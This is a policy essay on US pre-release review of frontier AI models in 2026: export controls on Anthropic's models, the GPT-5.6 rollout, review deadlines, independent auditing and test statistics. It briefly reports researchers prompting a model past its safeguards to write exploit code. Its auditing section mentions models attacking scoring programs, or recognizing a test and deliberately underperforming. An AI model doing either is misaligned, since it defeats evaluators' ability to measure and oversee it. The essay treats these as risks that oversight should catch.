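Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

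He did not order a shutdown, and Americans were still free to use both models. But the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export controls to get a recall. That is an inference, but it fits what an official told Axios at the time. The official said that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security.

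A report by Amazon researchers triggered the directive. They had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it identified software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same flaws and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit.

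Those are the company's own tests, and it had a product to get back on the market. The administration says Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but outsiders can't check without the evaluation.

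Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported from a copy of the letter that he reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". On 30 June he dropped the licence requirement for both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

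Sources differ on whether the disruption lasted 18 or 19 days. The export controls were in place for 18 days, from 12 to 30 June (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Most users waited 19 days, because Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June, the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source familiar with the matter said the reason was "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick, who spoke to Sam Altman that week, reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant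 part of the government had tested and approved the model.

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 government-approved companies. Altman told his staff officials would clear access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis*. OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the launch, but not that the government would vet each customer (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)).

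CAISI did further testing, although the June order gives it no task of its own, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The general release came on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Outsiders can't tell which changes officials insisted on and which OpenAI offered, and they have no decision to read because the White House maintains that it didn't make one.

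OpenAI described its case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's (Fortune, 2026). It wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that it was starting with selected partners at the government's request and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, which Kessler's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for something other companies may do without one. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications. Kessler told the committee that these letters don't necessarily go through that review, and that this one had not.

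*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, examines the two provisions cited in the letter. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the export regulations, allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

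Parts of this are defensible. The firm accepts that the public record supports a worry about foreign military intelligence, given what these models reportedly can do. The 2018 act also mentions informing a single company as one form of interim control, so a private letter is not improper in itself.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreign national prompts Fable and gets an answer. Under the regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. A Fable user never sees the model's source code or weights. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone is not a release. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export,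 and those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote.

Commerce could reply that access lets people copy the model through distillation, which involves sending it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. The essay answers by pointing out that the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from this kind of export, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers shouldn't count as a release just because someone could use them for distillation. This seems right as a reading of the rules, though it would be less persuasive if distillation turned out to be much easier than reverse engineering.

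Under another theory, from the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, a particular answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to build a controlled item. This theory avoids the argument about release, but Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers, and he named no controlled item that the answers would help anyone build.

The military-intelligence rule covers named countries, but the letter applied to every foreign national, including Canadians. Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement based on that rule. Four House members, two from each party, also asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

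The essay concedes that access to a model's weights probably is a release. Lutnick's legal argument was therefore strongest when applied to any foreign engineers at Anthropic who handled the weights, and weakest when applied to the general public, whose access was the problem he was trying to solve. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later. He did not withdraw the legal theory behind it, so the next company can't assume the theory is wrong.

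### Is it licensing?

When Axios reported that OpenAI had a "green light" for GPT-5.6, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release timing was entirely up to the companies. There is still a serious security case for government intervention. If a model can find unknown security flaws and write working attacks, a few weeks of wide access could do damage that switching it off won't repair.

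Other officials have been less careful with their words, and their statements make it hard to describe the review as voluntary. Lutnick posted that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the June order.

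Critics on the left and the right have both called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, argues that the president has taken control of the standards, early access and release dates without authority from Congress. Its author, Adam Conner, grants that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he worries that because the power is unpublished, a president could give the newest model to his own party before an election and keep it from the other party without anyone knowing.

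On the right, Thierer applied the term to the August framework. An analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the tech-friendly right, had predicted an involuntary licensing regime when Trump signed the order. On 26 June, he wrote in the foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for getting licensed.

A licence is ordinarily permission that you need beforehand and that the state can refuse, with a penalty for going ahead without it. Lutnick imposed that requirement for Anthropic's foreign customers, but only after the release. OpenAI's case is less clear, because no law stopped it from launching on 26 June. Whether it was free to refuse depends on what officials would have done next, and it had just seen what happened to its main competitor.

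Even so, the arrangement was less orderly than the word "licensing" suggests. In a 2024 paper, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a combination of minimum required experiments and a licence that depends at least partly on them. Nobody told Anthropic or OpenAI in advance which tests to pass, and the government did not hold back every capable model. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June, officials raised nothing like the objections they had made to Anthropic, although Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) judged that it rivalled Mythos. In June 2026, a company with a finished model had to guess whether anyone in Washington would object, whereas an applicant for a licence can read the requirements.

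### Why the review needs a statute

A president can't fix this with a better executive order, because an order can direct agencies but can't put new duties on private companies unless an existing law gives him that power. The June order cites no specific statute. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that Trump could not lawfully have required preclearance without an existing statute to support it or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would quickly have stopped him if he had tried. Instead, the government ran a voluntary review while reminding companies of powers that Congress had granted for other purposes.

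There are reasonable objections to a statute. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". The Just Security essay warns that a mandatory scheme could entrench the biggest companies, which helped to design the voluntary one. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug-style approval suits frontier AI, because the product is hard to define and nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms are.

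These are mostly objections to fixing the content of the tests in law. Congress could leave the tests to the agencies and legislate only the procedure: who decides, by when, and what explanation they must give. Such rules don't go out of date when a new model arrives, and there is more agreement on them than usual. Anthropic wrote on the evening it switched off Fable 5 that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a fair and transparent statutory process. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and access to the courts.

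### De Mooy's five questions

Michelle De Mooy, a consultant on AI governance, drew up a test for whatever emerged from the secret drafting. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, begins by granting that security review before release is reasonable. She then asks whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer these questions:

1. What makes a model covered?
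2. How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out?
3. Who decides who gets access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do if it believes a decision is wrong?
5. What will the public be told, and when?

In the summer of 2026, nobody in those positions could have fully answered any of these questions. The third, fourth and fifth are mostly about partner selection, appeals and public reporting, which raise separate problems. The first two depend on six things that a statute would have to settle.

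A law requiring pre-release review must state what triggers it. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before they finish training a model, whether it will face review. Lawmakers have often based the trigger on the amount of computing used in training. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have set it at 10²⁶. A company can measure computing in advance, but later fine-tuning can make a model more dangerous without pushing it over the threshold. De Mooy therefore uses the threshold to select which models are then tested for dangerous capabilities.

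A review period set by law needs an event that starts the clock. The June order has none, because it provides for government access "up to 30 days before they plan to release" the model to trusted partners, and so counts backwards from a date that the company picks and can move. The natural starting point is a dated receipt for a complete submission. The law also needs a rule about changes, because developers often keep adjusting a model until launch. Minor changes shouldn't restart the clock, but retraining that adds new skills should.

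Pre-release review needs a maximum period. The signed order's 30 days was a compromise rather than an estimate of how long testing takes. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) recounts that the May draft allowed 90 days and some in the industry had pushed for 14. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) doubts that 30 days is enough to test a model, settle disagreements with its developer and make repairs. The summer's two cases ended in less than 30 days, but Anthropic was fixing one known bypass, and OpenAI had already been showing officials its model for a month.

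The law needs a closed list of review outcomes. De Mooy's list is release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a bounded delay to collect more evidence, and restriction under a named legal authority. The law should allow only one delay, because a maximum length would have no effect if reviewers could choose another delay at each deadline.

The law needs to require written reasons, which De Mooy would tie to published standards, and to set a default for when time expires. She wants the default to be release, but the choice is closer than she suggests. The Brennan Center notes that CISA, one of the agencies that set up the testing, has lost a third of its staff. If an overstretched agency misses its deadline, a dangerous model could be released before the tests are finished. Release is still the better default, because an official who wants to stop a model then has to put their name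 to a decision, rather than block it by doing nothing and never have to explain why.

### Clocks the government already uses

Agencies already review sensitive transactions under deadlines, and in secret when necessary. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of departments led by the Treasury, examines foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. The Commerce Department reviews many encryption products before companies may export them freely, and the NSA receives some of the filings.

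| Review | What starts the clock | Longest period | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign investment | The committee accepts a complete notice | 45 days of review, 45 of investigation, 15 more in extraordinary circumstances, then 15 for the president | The deal can go ahead unless the president blocks it |
| Encryption exports | The company submits a classification request | 30 days, leaving out any time on hold | The company may export to most customers unless Commerce has objected |
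| June order | Nothing; the period counts back from a planned release | "Up to 30 days" | Not stated |

The encryption rule is the closest match. It covers a technology that intelligence agencies care about, sets the same 30-day period, and lets a company go ahead if it hears nothing. But an encryption review mostly establishes what a product is, which the maker can document. Testers of a frontier model try to find out what it can do, which even the developer may not know.

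In foreign-investment review, when the committee needs more time than the law allows, companies often withdraw their notice and file it again, which restarts the clock. Refiling is voluntary, but a company that declines may have its deal refused. A law on AI review should add up the days across repeated submissions of the same model, or reviews will exceed the 30-day limit in the same way.

### A model submitted on 1 March

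Suppose a company submits a model on 1 March, and the NSA confirms the same day that the submission is complete. The thirty-day review period ends on 31 March. On 24 March the model takes over the controls of a simulated water utility in some test runs and fails in others. The testers want three more weeks to find out why.

Under a rule of release by default, the NSA director has until 31 March to choose an outcome from the list. He could choose limited deployment based on the evidence he has. If he thinks the model should not be released at all, he has until the same date to persuade an official to sign an order restricting it, and that official must have the legal power to do so. If neither of them acts, the company may release the model on 1 April, and the file will contain the 1 March receipt and a notice that the period expired without a decision. If a water utility lost control of its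 pumps in May, investigators would know from these records who had let the deadline pass.

Now suppose the law allows one extension, with reasons, and requires someone other than the director to grant it, say the National Cyber Director. By 31 March she receives a written request listing the unfinished tests, why they are late and which result would change the outcome. She signs a 21-day extension, and the company gets a copy with the secret details removed. The director must decide by 21 April, and if he doesn't, the company may release the model on 22 April. The file contains the receipt, the request, the extension, and the decision or a notice of expiry. The company has lost three weeks, which matters when competitors release new models so often, but it knew the new deadline before the old one passed.

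With open-ended delay, nothing happens on 31 March. An official calls to say that colleagues are still looking at the model and would prefer the company to wait. The company could lawfully release on 1 April, but it waits because of what happened with Fable 5. In mid-May another official mentions that there are no more concerns, and the model goes on sale on 18 May. On paper, the company chose that date. The only record is whatever people wrote in emails and calendars, and the White House can accurately tell reporters that it granted no permission. GPT-5.6 went through a shorter version of this process.

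The extension rule looks best for a model like this one, where the testers have found something real and can say what they still need to learn. But no deadline will be effective if Commerce can send another is-informed letter the day after the deadline passes. Section 5(a) of the June order preserves the agencies' existing legal powers, as executive orders usually do.

The executive needs some power to act after a model's release, so Congress shouldn't simply take it away. The US government, UK AISI and others helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours by Anthropic's count, and the Amazon report still arrived after the model was on sale. The law could require any post-release order to name its legal authority and the new evidence behind it, and to lapse after perhaps two weeks unless an official renews it with written reasons. For longer restrictions, Mayer Brown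 points out that Commerce already has a holding category in its published export-control list. Once officials knew which technical features worried them, they could list those features there, and every developer would see the same rule.

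## Checking the tests through civilian and independent bodies

A legal deadline forces somebody to decide about a model, but a sound decision depends on a sound test. Suppose a model fails to take over a simulated water utility only because a technician connected the mock network wrongly. The NSA director could clear the model on time, with written reasons, and still be wrong. Somebody outside the testing team has to be able to find such mistakes.

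### Three jobs in one agency

The NSA helps build the benchmark, and its director decides which models are covered. The agency also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The June order doesn't assign anyone outside the group that built the tests to check them.

These jobs give the agency conflicting incentives. Companies offer early access only to covered models, so officials who want to try a new model have a reason to designate it. But the agency also wants to stay on good terms with its suppliers, which gives it a reason not to. Outsiders could allow for a bias in a known direction, but it's hard to allow for one that could go either way.

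Even an agency with no stake in the result would struggle to find faults in its own test, because people who made a wrong assumption when they built it will probably make it again when they check it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads the order as letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, leaving nobody with the right expertise in a position to catch an error.

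Splitting up the jobs would have drawbacks. Civilians who haven't broken into defended networks professionally may not know which steps of an attack are hard, so they may build an unrealistic mock network. Some test tasks may depend on flaws that the agency can show to only a few people. Each extra reviewer would also take time out of a 30-day review and increase the risk of a leak.

A sensible compromise would let the NSA write the hardest tasks and run them on its own machines, while another body reads the logs, orders reruns and says publicly whether the test was sound. Most of the expertise would stay at the agency, but its hackers, who might want the model for their own operations, would have no part in the designation.

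### CAISI until June 2026

President Joe Biden's administration created CAISI as the AI Safety Institute. Its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to their major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation early in Trump's second term.

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he lasted only four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department chose somebody else while Burns was still onboarding. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a different account from the Washington Post, in which the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Commerce presumably already knew where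 he had worked, so if the Post is right, the decision came from above the department.

His replacement was Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term. By May his centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, and the agreements it announced that month allowed classified testing. So the need for secrecy doesn't by itself explain why Trump gave the new benchmark to other agencies a month later.

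White House officials had CAISI take the announcement down while they finished the June order. Within about a week of the signing, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. This account comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. Hindustan Times reprinted the article under the title *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

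The same people described the motives on each side. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed to give security more weight in judging models. Some of their colleagues suspected that Cairncross and his allies mainly wanted more say over the process, and resented an order that gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI defended CAISI in talks with officials and publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. The company had practical reasons to prefer CAISI, since the two had worked together for years and security officials might delay OpenAI's releases. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow deployment.

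A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together. A few days later, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Cairncross and Bessent had clashed, so even the officials who wanted tighter security were not united.

CAISI was still silent in November, three months after officials had finished the framework. A shorter pause would have been easy to defend, because agencies that had just received a new classified task needed to work out what the older, public programme might reveal. The people who spoke to the Journal did not mention any secret that CAISI's earlier reports had exposed.

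### Testing without publishing

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to reverse the instruction. In his letter of 30 June, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and asked for the agency and CAISI to work together. He argued for publication partly on security grounds. CAISI had published findings of serious security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which American businesses could use to avoid unsafe products. A classified report on the same flaws would have reached very few of those businesses.

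CAISI went on testing privately, but officials could ignore what it found. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before Lutnick's export letter, with little effect on the decision. Neither federal officials nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to it. Fall resigned in July after three months, as Axios reported, and Arvind Raman, head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became acting director. *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the institute opened a separate civilian programme later that month to test AI in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

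The centre also has few staff and little money to test models made by some of the world's richest companies. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts its annual allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer counts $15 million for 2026 by including half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. By Transformer's count, UK AISI has almost six times as much funding and more than three times as many staff.

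Critics of CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House feared that officials there might alter or mute its findings. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money. They may be right, but a testing body that gains influence through closeness to the president can lose it after reporting one result the White House dislikes.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's existing work into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House budget rules let the bill's sponsors offer. A discussion draft of another bill, from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million. Writing the centre into law would make it harder to abolish, but Congress would have to add an explicit right to publish to prevent another instruction like the one in June.

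### Where to put the checker

The table compares seven bodies that could do the work. Some test models and others check the testers, so a good system would probably use more than one.

| Body | Who appoints | Access | Power to publish | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | The president, with Senate consent | Full access to its own tests; companies volunteer their models | Whatever it decides to release | It repeats its own mistakes, or favours its interests as a user |
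| Civilian agency with cleared staff, such as CAISI | The Commerce Department, with the White House able to intervene | Voluntary agreements, including classified work | Depends on permission from above | Officials remove its head or stop its reports |
| UK AISI | The British government | Voluntary, often before release | Publishes many results and withholds sensitive details | Companies withdraw, or ministers lose their taste for publication |
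| European Commission | National governments propose commissioners and the European Parliament approves them | Legal power to demand documents and access to models | Can publish, but must protect confidential information | Slow procedure, and no view of American classified tests |
| NSA inspector general | The president, with Senate consent | The agency's own records, including secret ones | Unclassified reports or summaries | The president fires the inspector |
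| Government Accountability Office | The president, with Senate consent, for a single 15-year term | Broad, but weak against intelligence agencies | Public reports, with secret versions for Congress | An agency refuses or delays |
| Private auditors under state law | The company hires them | What the law and the contract provide | Mostly through the company | The auditor wants to keep the client |

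UK AISI has little formal power, as Transformer points out. It can't give companies orders and, much like CAISI, depends on voluntary access. Yet OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. UK AISI's technology chief, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became its interim director in September 2025. Despite these ties to political leaders and the intelligence services, it still publishes figures as awkward for a developer as its Astra results. The American problem may have less to do with CAISI's place in government than with whether its superiors tolerate bad news in public.

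The European Commission is the only one of these bodies that can compel a private company to give it access to a model. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a general-purpose model through an interface or its source code, and appoint independent experts. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026. They would let Europeans repeat some of the NSA's work on the same model, which could be a useful check, but would not let anyone inspect the NSA's tasks or logs.

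The most natural candidate to check the tests is the NSA's inspector general, who can read the agency's secret records and find out whether testers followed their own procedures. Inspectors general employ more auditors and investigators than machine-learning researchers, so this one would need technical help. The inspector general is also vulnerable to removal by the president. Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, and a federal judge later ruled the firings illegal but did not reinstate them.

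The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes for Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, is better protected from dismissal because only Congress can remove them. But the law bars the office from suing for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. If the president designated the benchmark this way, the auditors would depend on the NSA's cooperation or on pressure from a congressional committee.

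States have turned to private auditors. California's 2025 law on frontier developers, SB 53, requires large companies to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing their models, but doesn't require them to hire any. Illinois requires independent audits. Neither state can make the NSA open its files, so these auditors check a company's account of its own safety work. This check is useful where the federal review has missed something, but it can't show that the review was sound.

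A familiar weakness of outside audits is that the client controls the auditor. Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have promoted independent evaluators, but the AP noted that the companies can limit evaluators' access and drop them. The Obernolte and Trahan draft would have CAISI license and oversee auditing firms, which would at least give auditors a reason not to be too agreeable. Frontier companies would have to retain a licensed auditor, though they could ignore its advice. Neither these auditors nor the external ones that the Accord companies have agreed to use would provide a check on the government, since they examine the companies instead.

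### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

Liu proposes that, within the terms of the June order, the defence department name some federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. Outside organisations, such as universities and nonprofits, run these laboratories for a government sponsor. Liu suggests four centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings and cleared technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for government use.

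In the other half of the proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners. The criteria would be based on what an organisation does, so that a hospital or a power company could see whether it qualified.

Liu admits that an extra assessor takes time and money, but thinks the existing contracts make this manageable. A harder objection is that an assessor can be independent of AI companies without being independent of the NSA. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that these centres must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that sponsors them. This relationship is meant to let them give objective advice, and often it probably does. But the NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses centre on Liu's list. If that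 centre found the benchmark badly flawed, it would be reporting a fault in its main customer's work.

The defence department's other laboratories are better placed, though they belong to the same department as the NSA. An alternative is the new centre for the Commerce Department proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*. The centre could recruit from the same pool as industry, develop ways to measure AI models and identify security risks. Commerce has its own interest in AI companies' success, but it doesn't run hacking operations. However, building the centre and getting security clearances for its staff would take time, and new models would keep arriving in the meantime.

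### What an auditor would need to see

All of these bodies would need more than a summary of scores. An auditor would have to start by examining the tasks to see whether success at them means what the NSA thinks it means. A model might complete a simulated break-in because somebody left a password in a file where no real company would keep it, or fail because a server crashed. The best check is to have people attempt the task. If competent hackers can't finish it because it's broken, a model's failure at it doesn't measure the model's ability.

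The auditor also needs to know how hard the testers tried. A language model on its own only produces text, so testers connect it to software that lets it run commands, read the results and keep notes. If they choose poor tools, stop runs early or write confusing instructions, they will underestimate what a determined attacker could do with the same model. The auditor should see the instructions, the tools, the spending limit per run and any setups the testers abandoned. It's a bad sign if they tuned the setup carefully for one company's model and used the default for another's.

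The raw logs come next, and they record each command, reply and error. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, gave the AP the example of an agent booking a flight. A tester who only checks whether the booking exists may miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way. In a hacking test, the log could show that the model attacked the scoring program instead of the network, found a published solution, or identified the task as a likely test and then underperformed. Testers who saw only the final result would record a success or failure in each case without learning how well the model can hack.

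Reading every log may take too long, but an auditor can find errors by reading a random sample. If the testers scored one run in ten wrongly, an auditor who reads 20 randomly chosen logs has about an 88% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.9²⁰), compared with about 41% for five logs. The auditor, not the agency, should choose the sample. Two people should then score the same logs without seeing each other's answers or the company's name, because deciding whether a half-finished attack counts as a success often takes some judgement.

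Finally, the auditor should rerun part of the test on the exact version of the model that the NSA tested. The two scores will rarely match. Suppose the NSA recorded three successes in ten runs and the auditor gets one in ten. When two sets of ten runs contain four successes in total, chance alone splits them at least that unevenly about 58% of the time. The auditor would need to do more runs, or find a fault in the logs, before accusing anybody of getting the score wrong.

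### Three successes in ten runs

UK AISI's test of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that preceded Mythos 5, shows that a few runs give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. The model finished a simulated network attack in 3 of 10 runs. The best single estimate of its success rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in 10 runs only about one time in 40, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. Every rate in between is reasonably compatible with the result.

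An interval that wide is no embarrassment to UK AISI, which was reporting a result. It becomes a problem when an official turns such a result into a legal category. The NSA hasn't disclosed its rule, so take an invented one that designates any model with at least three successes in ten runs. If each run is independent and the model's true success rate is p, the chance of exactly k successes in n runs is

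C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs succeed. For a model with a true rate of 20%, the chances of zero, one and two successes are 10.7%, 26.8% and 30.2%. They add up to 67.8%, so the rule designates the model the other 32% of the time. For a model with a true rate of 40%, the chances of zero, one and two successes add up to about 17%, and in those cases the rule misses it.

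The next table shows how often the rule designates models with different true rates, and how often it would do so if the testers kept the 30% cut-off but did 100 runs.

| True success rate | Designated at 3 or more in 10 | Designated at 30 or more in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | Less than 0.1% |
| 20% | 32% | 1% |
| 30% | 62% | 54% |
| 40% | 83% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% | More than 99.9% |

With ten runs, two companies could submit equally capable models and get opposite results by chance. More runs usually prevent this, but for models very close to the cut-off, the result stays nearly random however many runs the testers do. A rule that acknowledged this would have a third result for those models, such as more testing within a fixed limit.

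Changing the cut-off reduces one error only by increasing the other. If the NSA set the cut-off at two successes in ten, it would miss the 40% model only about 5% of the time, but it would designate the 20% model about 62% of the time. The better cut-off depends on how the harm from missing a dangerous model compares with the harm from delaying a less dangerous one. That is a policy choice, which officials could explain in public without revealing any test tasks.

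Cost is not a strong reason to keep samples small. A typical run of UK AISI's Zero Energy test cost $168, so 100 runs would cost $16,800, and testers with enough copies of the mock network could do them in parallel. Building and supervising those copies would add to the cost, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of wrongly delaying a frontier model by a month.

An auditor should also ask how many times the company submitted the model and how many tasks the agency tested it on. Suppose a model with a true success rate of 40% avoids designation if it has fewer than three successes in ten runs. Its chance of avoiding designation is 17% on one attempt, but rises to about 42% if the company may resubmit it after trivial changes and gets three attempts. Repeated testing can also favor the agency. If the agency runs five unrelated tasks and designates any model that reaches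 three in ten on at least one, a model with a true rate of 20% on each has about an 86% chance of being designated. The testers should therefore write down the number of tasks, runs and permitted retests before they start.

Even a perfectly measured success rate isn't enough to determine how dangerous a model is. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Real defenders may notice the early failures and lock the attacker out, so the risk also depends on how easily those failures are detected. And if the model is tested with badly chosen tools, 100 runs will produce a narrow interval around the wrong success rate.

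### The telephone-records review

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog for counterterrorism measures, saw the evidence for one secret NSA programme and disagreed with the agency. Its access matters because intelligence agencies often say that outsiders can't judge a secret programme without seeing the evidence. The board's five members need Senate confirmation and serve staggered six-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party.

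In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, which revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' telephone calls. The records included numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that this and other agency surveillance programmes had helped to prevent more than 50 terrorist plots. Thirteen senators from both parties asked the board to investigate and write an unclassified report.

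The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) describes how the board studied the program and kept control of its conclusions. Board members received classified briefings from the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and others, and watched a demonstration of the system at the NSA. They also read secret court opinions and reports by inspectors general. They gave the intelligence agencies parts of the draft to check for factual errors, but left out the conclusions and recommendations. Officials then reviewed the text for classified material, and none of the resulting changes affected the analysis. An auditor of a classified AI test could follow the same procedure.

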